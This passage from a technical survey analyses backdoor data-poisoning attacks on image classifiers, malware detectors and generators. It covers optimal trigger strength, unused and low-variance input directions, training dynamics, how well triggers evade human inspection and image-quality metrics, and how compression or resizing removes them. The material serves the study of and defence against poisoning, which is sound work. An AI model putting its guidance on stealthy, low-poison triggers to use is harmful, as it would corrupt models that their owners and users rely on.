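- A = λ + τs_μ² + τ‖μ‖², where s_μ² is the variance along μ
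- P = λ + τs_μ² + τ(1 − ρ)‖μ‖²
- Q = λ + τs_μ² + 2τ(1 − ρ)‖μ‖².

As before, the positive number τ does not depend on the trigger. For a small r, the top of the fraction grows in proportion to r while the bottom hardly changes. For a large r, the r² term dominates and b falls. The peak is at

r² = AV/(τρP).

With τ = 1, λ = 0.1, ‖μ‖² = s_μ² = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the weight peaks at 0.36 if the variance along the trigger is 0.1, at a trigger strength in training of about 2.0. If the variance is 1, the weight peaks at only 0.15, at a strength of about 4.7. A low-variance direction therefore gives the attacker a larger weight with a weaker trigger.

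For the trigger variance of 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Training strength | Weight along the trigger | Average score of a clean non-target input | Test strength that brings this score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.43 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.44 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.45 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −0.46 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.14 | −0.46 | 3.3 |

Training with a trigger of length 10 is worse for this attacker than training with one of length 0.5. When the training trigger is long, the average poisoned sample scores close to its label of 1. The clean part of the sample contributes about −0.46, so the trigger has to contribute about 1.46. The weight along the trigger therefore falls roughly as 1.46/r, where r is the trigger's length in training.

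When fewer samples are poisoned, the weight peaks at a stronger training trigger. At a poisoning rate ρ of 1%, it peaks at a training strength of about 4.5 and reaches only 0.16. The best training strength scales approximately as ρ^(−1/2), with the same exponent as in the linear scaling law.

Raising the poisoning rate can slightly lower the weight. At a training strength of 10, the weight falls from 0.142 to 0.134 when the rate rises from 10% to 40%.

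Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also exists for common losses other than squared loss, including the logistic loss, which barely changes once a sample is well on the correct side of the boundary. With logistic loss, the weight along a very strong training trigger falls at least as fast as (log r)/r, up to a constant factor.

### Why clean accuracy rises

A stronger training trigger also moves the scores of clean inputs slightly further from zero, as the third column of the table shows, because the poison disturbs the other weights less. With unlimited data, this need not improve accuracy, since doubling all the weights, for example, doubles every score without changing any label.

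With limited data, the learned weights also contain random errors, which add noise to the scores. Flynn and colleagues show that the clean accuracy of a linear classifier is

Φ(w·μ / √(w·(Cw))),

where C is now the covariance matrix. The top of the fraction is the average score of a clean input from the target class, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the scores. Part of that standard deviation grows with the weight along the class difference, but the part due to random errors does not. When the weight along the class difference increases, the average score therefore grows faster than the standard deviation, and accuracy improves.

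Flynn and colleagues measured these parts for aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, with about 0.32 dimensions per training sample and a 5% poisoning rate. The class difference accounted for 79.9% of the variance of the scores, random errors for 19.7%, and the trigger itself for less than 0.5%. A theory that assumed unlimited data would leave out the random errors, which are about a fifth of the variance, and with them this reason for the rise in accuracy.

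### The same curves in experiments

Flynn and colleagues also trained logistic regression on the same photographs, with the test strength fixed at 0.5. As the training strength increased, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave nearly the same curves, and both sets of curves closely matched the theoretical predictions. The peak therefore does not depend on the Gaussian assumption, at least for this pair of classes.

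ResNet-18 showed the same pattern in the experiment with a corner trigger, averaged over 25 runs. The proofs do not cover deep networks, which can respond to a strong trigger in ways that a single weight cannot describe. ResNet-18's attack success rate may have fallen because the network learned to recognise only strong triggers, and a test trigger of 0.5 no longer resembled the poison closely enough. The curves alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the one in the linear theory, where the weight shrinks.

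## Do real data and trained networks have unused directions?

People may call a dataset low-dimensional because some input coordinates never change, because the data lie close to a flat subspace, or because they lie on a curved surface that a few numbers can describe. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any length can succeed, but their theorem requires a direction in which the data have exactly zero variance. Constant coordinates provide such a direction, whereas data that are only close to a flat subspace do not, and data on a curved surface may not.

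### Constant pixels

In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are constant coordinates, black in all 60,000 training images. Each of them is an unused direction, and so is any combination of them. They exist because MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and centred it in a 28 by 28 image, which leaves much of the border black. Datasets of photographs rarely have constant pixels, because any part of the frame can be bright in one picture and dark in another.

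A direction can also look unused only because the training set is small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and 10,000 photographs can vary along at most 9,999 directions. At least 140,529 directions therefore have zero variance in the training set, but new photographs will vary along many of them. If a model puts a large weight on such a direction to fit the poisoned examples, that weight will also add noise to its scores for new clean inputs.

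### Directions with little variance

The covariance matrix shows how close a dataset comes to a flat subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted how many eigenvectors it takes to account for most of the variance in two image sets:

| Dataset | Values per image | Directions for 90% of the variance | Directions for 95% |
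|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

The last 5% of the variance still matters. In MNIST it is spread over 631 directions, with a typical standard deviation about a quarter of the average over all directions. The ratio for CIFAR-10 is slightly lower. The variance is spread very unevenly among these directions, so the last few eigenvectors have much less.

These image sets therefore have many low-variance directions, but the figures show no evidence of unused ones apart from those in MNIST's border. An attacker can still exploit low-variance directions, as Flynn and colleagues found when they tested 20 eigenvectors on ResNet-18. However, the guarantee for triggers of any length does not apply to these directions.

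### Curved surfaces

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a data point can move while staying among the data. One way to estimate it is to measure how fast the number of a point's neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a plane, even if the line or plane is bent.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used nearest neighbours in this way to estimate roughly 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the MNIST digits lay in a flat 13-dimensional subspace, 13 eigenvectors would capture all of their variance. Capturing 90% takes 86, so the digits must lie on a curved surface that bends through many more directions than it has dimensions.

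Wang and colleagues say that low-rank embeddings, which would satisfy their theorem's condition, are particularly common in image classification, and they cite a 2009 survey of manifold learning. This citation is weak support because the condition is about flat surfaces, and manifold learning mostly deals with curved ones.

### Rare values in malware data

Malware detectors often work from lists of measurements whose values are very unevenly distributed. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, studied how this helps an attacker. They used three datasets:

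- EMBER describes Windows programs by 2,351 features, such as the number of sections in a file. Its labelled training set has 300,000 harmless and 300,000 malicious programs.
- Their version of DREBIN describes Android apps by 1,507 yes-or-no features, with 120,000 harmless and 100,000 malicious apps for training.
- Contagio has about 20,000 PDF files, each with 135 features.

Many EMBER features have an enormous range, but nearly all programs have values in a small part of it. Tian and colleagues call the rest of the range sparse. A sparse region is different from a low-variance direction. Before training their neural network on EMBER, they rescaled the features to a variance of 1. This removes differences in variance between individual features, but rare values still stand out. For example, if a feature is 0 in all but one of every 10,000 programs, its rare value lies about 100 standard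 deviations from the mean.

The attack uses correctly labelled poison. The attacker gives some harmless programs an unusual combination of feature values, and the detector learns to treat that combination as a sign of harmlessness. Malware with the same combination then passes as harmless. Before poisoning, the networks caught at least 99.9% of the malware marked with these combinations. Afterwards they caught much less:

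| Dataset | Poisoned programs | Features in the trigger | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 30 | 4 | 0.22% |
| EMBER | 30 | 16 | 0.013% |
| DREBIN | 10 | 4 | 53% |
| DREBIN | 10 | 16 | 4.8% |
| DREBIN | 10 | 32 | 0.47% |
| DREBIN | 1,000 | 4 | 1.4% |

Thirty programs are 0.01% of the harmless class in EMBER, and ten are slightly less than 0.01% in DREBIN. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99.3% on EMBER and 98.3% on DREBIN, and the share of harmless programs that the detector flagged rose by at most 0.11 percentage points. In a separate test on EMBER, a single poisoned program reduced the detection of marked malware to zero.

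Triggers have to be longer in DREBIN because a yes-or-no feature has only two values, and neither is likely to be as rare as an extreme number in EMBER. A combination of 32 values can be rare even if each value is fairly common.

With the same 30 poisoned EMBER programs and four features, the detector still caught 49% to 60% of marked malware when the trigger used features that strongly influence it, compared with 0.22% when the trigger was sparse, which helps isolate the effect of sparsity. Adding more poisoned programs that were typical of harmless software weakened the attack, because the detector could already recognise them without learning the trigger.

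The attack also worked when the attacker had separate data and changed only features they could alter in a working file. With 30 poisoned programs, 0.018% of marked malware was detected on EMBER, and with 100, 0.045% was detected on DREBIN. The attack carried over poorly to LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the trees' if-then rules, but they don't test that explanation.

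The best evidence that sparsity causes the weakness is that reducing sparsity makes the attack harder. Tian and colleagues merged thinly populated ranges of each EMBER feature until every range held at least 8% of the samples. Clean accuracy was still 99.2%, but an attacker who knew about the change needed more than 2,000 poisoned programs to push detection of marked malware below about 41%. On DREBIN, where they could only drop rare features, the improvement was modest.

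### Inputs that clean data never contain

Some input formats can represent things that no clean sample contains. The original form of DREBIN has more than 2.3 million features because it gives separate coordinates to items such as individual network addresses and app components. If an attacker invents an address, its coordinate is zero in every clean app, so that coordinate is an exactly unused direction.

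Tian and colleagues tested triggers made of 16 new features. The new features worked about as well as rare existing ones when they put the triggers in unusual harmless apps, but the attack was weaker when they chose the apps by an older method. So even an exactly unused direction does not guarantee a strong backdoor when the poison is correctly labelled. An owner who selects features before training can also remove some of the attacker's new features, because the usual selection method drops features that add nothing to the others.

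Wang and colleagues rely on an unused input of this kind when they test their theorem for generative models on a diffusion model. The theorem allows triggers of any length, as in classification, because the overlap between clean and triggered data depends only on the inputs, whether the outputs are labels, images or sentences.

The unfamiliar class label in that test was "10", an eleventh label in addition to the ten for MNIST digits. The average squared difference from the intended images was below 0.01 for both the 7s with a square in the corner and the ordinary digits.

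A common way to encode a label is as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the class. In that encoding, "10" is as far from "7" as "7" is from "3". The model only had to learn one more class, which is an ordinary task for such models. Testing the theorem's claim about length would require a continuous input and a series of progressively shorter shifts.

The average squared error is also too coarse to confirm that the model learned the square. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out a white square of 2 by 2 pixels adds only about 0.005 to the error. The published pictures are better evidence because the square is visible in them.

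### Weights that training does not change

A neural network can respond to an unused direction even if nobody has poisoned its data. The model that Melamed and colleagues study has one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

Here wᵢ is the vector of input weights of neuron i, and uᵢ is a fixed output weight of +1/√m or −1/√m. The input weights start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d. Gradient descent then trains them on the logistic loss, with no penalty term.

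For each training sample x, the gradient with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x, so every update is a linear combination of training inputs. If the inputs all lie in the clean subspace, the updates do too, and the part of wᵢ outside the subspace keeps its random starting value. In the support vector machine, by contrast, the penalty sets the weight along an unused direction to zero when there is no poison.

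The leftover weights do not affect clean inputs, but they make the output change when an input leaves the subspace. Suppose clean data fill s of the d dimensions and an input activates k of the m neurons. The part of each wᵢ outside the subspace has a squared length of about (d − s)/d. Each active neuron contributes this part multiplied by uᵢ, whose square is 1/m, and the random contributions are nearly at right angles to each other. Adding up the squared lengths gives a slope of about √(k(d − s)/(md)) in the steepest unused direction. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope is at least

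√(k(d − s)/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−(d − s)/16). For MNIST's 67 constant pixels, with half the neurons active, this is about 0.15 per unit of length, with a probability of at least 98%.

The steepest direction depends on the random starting weights, which an attacker who only supplies data does not know. The typical slope along one constant pixel chosen in advance is only about 0.025, so lighting that pixel fully would change the output of a cleanly trained network very little.

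Poisoning changes this because the poisoned samples lie outside the clean subspace, so their updates can move the first-layer weights along the trigger direction v. Clean samples have no component along v, so their updates don't move the weights in that direction. The same reasoning holds for deeper networks as long as the first layer gives every input coordinate its own weights.

### How far the sensitivity result goes

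Melamed and colleagues also prove that one unused direction can serve for every clean input. A long enough shift along it flips a positive output to negative, and the opposite shift flips a negative one. The required length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/(d − s)),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other label. If half the directions are unused and k′ is a quarter of m, this comes to 64 times |N(x)|. An MNIST image with every pixel white has a length of only 28, so for an output of 1 the bound is longer than any image. It becomes informative only in much higher dimensions, where typical inputs are longer.

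The theorem also requires d − s, the number of unused directions, to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With d = 784, even a network of two neurons would need about 258 unused directions, but MNIST has only 67 constant pixels.

The experiments go further than the proof. In one, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits that they had first flattened onto 32 directions. They measured how far they had to move 200 inputs to change the labels the networks gave them. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with shifts outside the clean subspace, but hardly changed how easily shifts within it fooled them. This fits the explanation that leftover starting weights cause the sensitivity, but the experiment used only data that the researchers had made exactly flat.

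A penalty on large weights also shrinks the leftover weights. With step size h and penalty λ, each step multiplies them by 1 − hλ, so with h = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 they halve in about 14,000 steps. Poisoned samples keep pushing the weight along v back up, so the penalty does not simply erase a backdoor.

The argument about untouched weights does not hold for convolutional networks such as ResNet-18. These networks slide the same small filter across the whole image, so the weights applied to a black corner are also applied to the strokes of the digit, and training changes them. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and data that lie on curved surfaces to future work.

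### A race between the trigger and the features

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) follow the training of a small convolutional network step by step. Each input in their model has several patches. One patch holds one of K useful features, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, and the remaining patches hold random noise. The features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The attacker replaces one noise patch with the trigger η, which is at right angles to every feature, and changes the label.

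Each feature appears in about one in K samples, while the trigger appears in a share ρ. The network learns a pattern faster if it is common or long. Li and Liu prove that it learns both the trigger and the features, and the trigger first, if

ρ‖η‖² is much larger than 1/K.

With 100 features and a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger is as common as each feature, so it must be longer than a feature to satisfy the condition. With more features, each is rarer, so a shorter trigger is enough. For a fixed K, the required length scales as ρ^(−1/2), as in the linear scaling law of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*.

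A network trained on clean data rarely gives the target label to inputs with the trigger, according to a companion theorem. This agrees with the small slope along a direction chosen in advance.

The data in this model do use the trigger's direction, because the noise varies equally in all directions, including along η, although its variance in any one direction is small. The theorem also requires the trigger's length to stay above some positive constant, so it does not cover arbitrarily faint triggers.

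The theorem's other conditions are far from realistic. The number of training samples, multiplied by K and by the square of the number of patches, must be much smaller than √d, where d is the number of values in a patch. Even if a patch had as many values as a whole MNIST image, √d would be only 28, so the theorem would allow only a few samples.

### What the convolutional experiments found

Li and Liu's experiments use ordinary datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a corner patch and a 5% poisoning rate, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean images during the first five passes through the data, as the theory predicts.

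They also varied the size of the training set and the poisoning rate on MNIST. The table gives the lowest rate they tried that pushed the attack success rate above 95%, together with the number of poisoned samples it implies:

| Training samples | Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

With 2,000 training samples, even 200 poisoned ones gave a success rate of only 69%. Li and Liu take the falling share of poison as support for their condition on the amount of poison. But for a fixed trigger and a fixed number of features, that condition requires a fixed share, and here the number of poisoned samples stayed roughly constant while their share fell. Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the required number does not depend on the amount of clean data, fits the table better. The share may also have fallen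 because a larger training set usually means more weight updates in each pass, which gives the network more chances to learn the trigger.

### Right angles between weight changes

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that networks initially learn the backdoor faster than the clean task. They treat training as two tasks in sequence, first the backdoor and then the clean task, and ask why learning the second does not erase the first. Their attacker is allowed to control the whole training process, which a data-poisoning attacker cannot do.

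Zhang and colleagues' answer is a kind of orthogonality between directions in the space of the network's weights, not in the space of inputs. The gradient of the network's output on a triggered input shows how each weight affects that output. If later training on clean data moves the weights at right angles to this gradient, the output stays the same to a first approximation. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming that the network's output is linear in its weights near the point where it has learned the backdoor. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the important question is whether real networks meet the condition.

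They tested the sequence directly by training ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for another 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Training on clean images evidently did very little to remove what the network had learned about the trigger.

The angle was 71° after the first stage and 73° after the second. It was 79° when the network trained on clean and poisoned images together throughout. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal for deep networks. This is a loose standard, since two random directions in a space of millions of weights are almost always within a fraction of a degree of 90°. An angle of 73° has a cosine of about 0.3, so near-orthogonality may explain only part of why the backdoor survived.

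For a linear model, orthogonality in weight space and in input space can coincide. The gradient of the score x·w with respect to w is x, so a standalone poisoned sample in an unused direction has a gradient orthogonal to that of every clean sample. A shifted sample x + η does not, because its gradient still contains the clean image x. In a deep network, the two kinds of orthogonality differ more. The corner patch had a high orthogonality score on CIFAR-10, although the corners of photographs vary a lot. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the trigger lies in an unused input direction.

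The other property they measure is linearity, meaning that the target output depends almost linearly on triggered inputs. A flat boundary can then separate the backdoor's region from the clean one. The corner patch scored 0.99 for linearity after joint training. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network with a near-perfect backdoor implements it with an affine map (a linear function plus a constant). This makes the linear theory more relevant to deep networks, at least for simple triggers.

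Zhang and colleagues scored 14 attacks this way on CIFAR-10. Some worked despite low orthogonality or low linearity, so neither property is necessary for a backdoor.

### Directions inside the network

An unused input direction exists before training begins, but a network's internal features, the numbers that its hidden layers compute, depend on weights that the poison helps determine. Wang and colleagues' theorems allow the input to be a list of these features instead of raw pixels. However, the theorems assume a fixed shift, and a fixed change to the pixels usually changes the features by a different amount in each image.

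In a poisoned network, the features of poisoned samples tend to form clusters well separated from those of clean samples, according to earlier work reviewed in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). The paper also cites two attacks, Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch, that Qi and colleagues designed as counterexamples. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment, triggered images did not cluster with clean images of the target class in the network's final features, even though the attack aims to give both the same label.

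These clusters appear after the network has trained on the poisoned data, and that training may itself have created the separation. To find out whether the direction was unused beforehand, researchers would have to measure the variance of the same features in a network trained only on clean data. The result could also differ between kinds of model. Li and Liu measured an image classifier, so their results do not show whether the hidden layers of a language model leave any directions unused on ordinary text.

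## When do people fail to notice the trigger?

A person could catch a backdoor by looking at a poisoned training input, checking its label, or looking at an attacked input at test time. Even if the trigger is invisible in both inputs, the label can still reveal the attack.

### The label as a clue

Suppose the attacker adds a faint trigger to a photograph of a dog and labels it "aeroplane". The photograph looks normal, but anyone who checks it against the label can see that the label is wrong. Yang and colleagues, and Dao, Doan and Wong in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, name this mismatch as a weakness of poisoned data with wrong labels. Making the trigger fainter doesn't hide the wrong label, because a reviewer only has to recognise the dog.

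The chance of finding a wrongly labelled poisoned sample depends on the poisoning rate. If 5% of the training samples are wrongly labelled poison, a reviewer who checks 100 random samples has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one. With only 50 poisoned images among 600,000, as in the attack by Chen and colleagues, a reviewer would have to check about 8,300 images to have a 50% chance of seeing one. A single wrong label is also weak evidence of an attack, because unpoisoned datasets contain labelling mistakes too.

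Clean-label poisoning removes this clue, but it usually makes the attack weaker, because the model can learn the label without the trigger. It also restricts the attacker to poisoning images of the target class. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, this limits the poisoning rate to 1%.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks on four image datasets. The table gives their attack success rates on ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. *BadNets* adds a corner patch to images and mislabels them, while Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks with optimised triggers.

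| Dataset | Corner patch, wrong labels | Narcissus, correct labels | Grond, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98.9% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 33.1% | 43.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.0% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| Imagenette | 86.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |

Narcissus beat the patch on Tiny ImageNet, so keeping labels correct doesn't always make an attack much less effective. But Narcissus needs a stronger trigger at test time. On CIFAR-10, it changed pixel values by at most about 16 of 255 grey levels in training images and by up to 48 in attacked test images. A reviewer who sees only the training set therefore sees the fainter trigger.

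Dao and colleagues leave the trigger out of the training images. They slightly alter correctly labelled photographs of the target class so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on wrongly labelled photographs of the trigger. The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, that a person wears in front of the camera. Everyone can see the sunglasses, but few people would find them suspicious. The attacker must know the model's architecture and have photographs of the trigger.

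### Length is a poor guide to visibility

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A trigger of length 3 spread evenly over the image changes every value by 3/√3,072, or about 14 grey levels. A trigger of the same length confined to a 3 by 3 patch changes only 27 values, but each by 3/√27, or about 147 grey levels. The patch is obvious, while the spread trigger may look like slight grain or a small change in brightness.

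The most common measure of image distortion does not distinguish between them. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(d/‖η‖²)

when pixel values run from 0 to 1, where d is the number of values. Its unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Halving the trigger's length adds about 6 dB. Both triggers of length 3 have a PSNR of 25.3 dB, because the formula depends only on the length and the number of values. It takes no account of where the change is or what pattern it forms.

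The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows. In each window, let m₁ and m₂ be the average brightness of the two images, v₁ and v₂ their variances, and k their covariance. With the usual constants,

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + 0.0001)(2k + 0.0009) / ((m₁² + m₂² + 0.0001)(v₁ + v₂ + 0.0009)).

The overall score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM depends on the pattern of a change and on what lies beneath it. Take a window with an average brightness of 0.5 and change every value by 14 levels:

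- If the window is plain grey and the change alternates between brighter and darker, SSIM is about 0.24.
- If the same alternating change falls on a busy texture with a standard deviation of 0.2, SSIM is about 0.97.
- If the change brightens the whole window evenly, SSIM is about 0.99.

PSNR is 25.3 dB in all three cases. SSIM is closer to what people see, since grain lowers it more in a clear sky than in leaves, where grain is harder to notice. But SSIM is averaged over windows, so a small patch that affects only a few of them hardly lowers the overall score.

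Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how much two images differ in the internal features of a neural network trained to recognise objects. It compares features at several layers, with weights chosen to match people's judgements of which distorted image looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0. LPIPS also averages over the image, and it can miss changes that only weakly affect the network's features.

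Tajalli and colleagues measured real attacks on CIFAR-10, three of which have triggers of roughly length 3. WaNet, the attack that warps the image, is shorter:

| Trigger | Length | Largest change, in grey levels | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 2.84 | 207 | 25.8 dB | 0.956 | 0.004 |
| Adaptive Blend, in training | 2.63 | 36 | 26.4 dB | 0.903 | 0.014 |
| Narcissus, in training | 3.43 | 16 | 24.2 dB | 0.818 | 0.055 |
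| WaNet | 1.42 | 44 | 31.5 dB | 0.978 | 0.004 |

The corner patch scores as a smaller change than the two spread triggers on both SSIM and LPIPS, although it changes some values by 207 levels. Its LPIPS score is the same as that of WaNet, which people find much harder to spot. Ranking the triggers by their largest change to any value correctly puts the patch last, but it also puts Narcissus ahead of WaNet and does not reflect that Narcissus alters the whole image. Tajalli and colleagues call such measures imperfect proxies for human perception and recommend reporting several of them.

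### Fine detail and human vision

The attacker needs a change that is rare in clean data and hard for people to see. Fine patterns often meet both conditions. Brightening a whole photograph by 14 levels is also hard to notice, but it makes a poor trigger because clean photographs already differ a lot in overall brightness.

Patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel are rare in natural images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose two neighbours each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The variance is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 along the direction that brightens both equally, and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 along the direction that brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount. The lowest variance over a whole image therefore tends to lie along alternating patterns, which is why Yang and colleagues arrived at a checkerboard.

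Human vision is most sensitive to patterns with a few light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, and its sensitivity drops steeply for finer patterns. On an ordinary monitor with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 centimetres, one degree covers about 40 pixels, so stripes one pixel wide have about 20 cycles per degree, far above the range people see best. Low contrast makes them even harder to see.

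Low-variance patterns can still be easy to see in several situations. For example, if a viewer enlarges the image eight times, as people often do with tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, the same stripes have 2.5 cycles per degree, which is in the range where vision is most sensitive.

Triggers are also hard to hide on smooth surfaces. Dao and colleagues found that capping the change to each pixel often left fine noise that was noticeable on faces. They replaced the strict cap with a penalty on large changes and on differences between neighbouring pixels. The poisoned images looked better, and the attack success rate stayed the same or rose. Dao and colleagues optimised a separate change for each image instead of using a fixed vector, so their result does not contradict the theory of low-variance triggers.

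Low variance can also come from colour. The red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, so clean images can vary little along a pattern that raises red and lowers green, even if the pattern is smooth. People are poor at seeing fine colour detail, but they can notice a faint tint over a large area.

In MNIST, the unused directions are in the black border rather than in fine detail. The border has no texture to hide a change, so people easily notice a bright dot there and miss only a very faint one.

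### Tests with human inspectors

Only an experiment with people can establish whether they notice a trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2021) reported an early one in *WaNet*, expecting people to be bad at noticing slight distortions of shape. They took 25 photographs of traffic signs and made a triggered copy of each with each of five methods, WaNet and four older ones. For each method, 40 people were told how the attack worked and then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine or altered.

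| Method | Triggered images missed | Clean images wrongly flagged | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet was much harder to spot than the older triggers, but people still flagged 61% of the warped images and only 17% of the clean ones. Guessing would have produced equal rates. A round sign that was not quite round or a straight edge that curved slightly revealed some of the warps. Traffic signs have standard shapes, so a warp might be harder to notice in photographs of animals or landscapes. The attacker in this study also controls how the model trains, and a warp is not a fixed vector added to the image.

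Half of the images in this test had a trigger, far more than an inspector would see in practice. If 10 of 1,000 images were warped and people made errors at the same rates, they would flag about 6 warped images and 172 clean ones. Only about one in 30 flagged images would be poisoned.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that triggers are harder to identify in AI-generated images than in natural ones, because generated images contain unavoidable flaws. Their attack builds the trigger into the generation process and keeps the labels correct.

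Inspectors who know about an attack, like those in the WaNet test, have an advantage over an ordinary dataset reviewer. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which hides brand logos in training images for image generators, uses a more realistic task. People see 25 poisoned and 25 original images one at a time and accept or reject each based on its quality, how well it matches the accompanying text and whether it shows signs of manipulation.

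### What a fainter trigger costs

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how attack success changes as a trigger becomes fainter. In its universal attack, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has its own trigger, so the attacker can choose any target label at test time. A neural network generates the triggers under a limit on PSNR. The paper compares them with a universal attack from 2024 that blends a visible pattern into the image.

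The table combines their measurements for ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, or about eight images per class. The typical change is the root-mean-square change implied by the PSNR.

| Attack | PSNR | Typical change, in grey levels | SSIM | LPIPS | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 19.3 dB | 28 | 0.824 | 0.297 | 92.9% |
| IU | 26.4 dB | 12 | 0.694 | 0.414 | 93.1% |
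| IU | 28.7 dB | 9 | 0.785 | 0.319 | 92.0% |
| IU | 30.0 dB | 8 | 0.895 | 0.280 | 91.3% |
| IU | 32.4 dB | 6 | 0.897 | 0.235 | 83.4% |
| IU | 34.1 dB | 5 | 0.906 | 0.191 | 82.0% |

(One caption in the paper gives the poisoning rate for these success rates as 0.062%. That would be less than one image per class, and another comparison in the paper lists the 30 dB result under 0.62%.)

The attack's success rate fell by about 11 percentage points as the PSNR rose from 26 to 34 dB, with most of that drop between 30 and 32 dB. The size of the drop depends heavily on how the triggers are designed. IU normally links the triggers of similar classes so that poison for one class also strengthens the others. Without these links, the success rate fell from 83.9% to 1.1% over the same range.

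Whether people would miss these triggers is less certain. At 26 and 28 dB, IU's images are more distorted than those of the earlier attack when measured by either SSIM or LPIPS, despite their higher PSNR. Lin and colleagues chose their range because most earlier "invisible" attacks fall within it. They publish enlarged examples and describe the trigger as imperceptible, but they did not test this with human inspectors.

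Even a perfectly invisible trigger would leave one clue here, because the poisoned images are mislabeled. Each class would contain about eight images of something else among some 1,300 correctly labeled ones, and a reviewer scrolling through the thumbnails might spot them.

### Rounding, resizing, compression and cameras

In theory, a trigger in an unused direction can be as short as the attacker likes if there is enough data. Ordinary image files set a practical minimum because they store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. For example, a trigger of length 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.46 on this scale, so rounding to the nearest whole number removes the trigger completely.

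A trigger that changes every value by one level has a length of about 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The shortest trigger that remains after rounding to whole levels changes one value by one level and has a length of 0.004. Datasets that store decimals do not have this minimum.

Resizing affects fine patterns most. If software halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, a one-pixel checkerboard disappears, because every block contains two brighter and two darker pixels. A smooth change in brightness survives. If the owner shrinks the training images, the model cannot learn the checkerboard. If the owner shrinks only the test images, the model still learns the backdoor, but resizing removes the trigger before the image reaches the model.

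JPEG compression also removes fine detail first, on the assumption that people will not miss it. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, generally more coarsely for finer patterns. With the standard brightness table at quality 50, a checkerboard that changes brightness by 7 levels in either direction vanishes from a plain area, while one of 10 levels leaves a trace. At higher quality settings, fainter patterns survive. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution, which blurs fine colour patterns.

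Cameras add blur, noise, glare and small shifts. A sideways shift of one pixel swaps the bright and dark squares of a one-pixel checkerboard, turning the trigger η into −η. For a linear classifier, the trigger would then push the score away from the target label.

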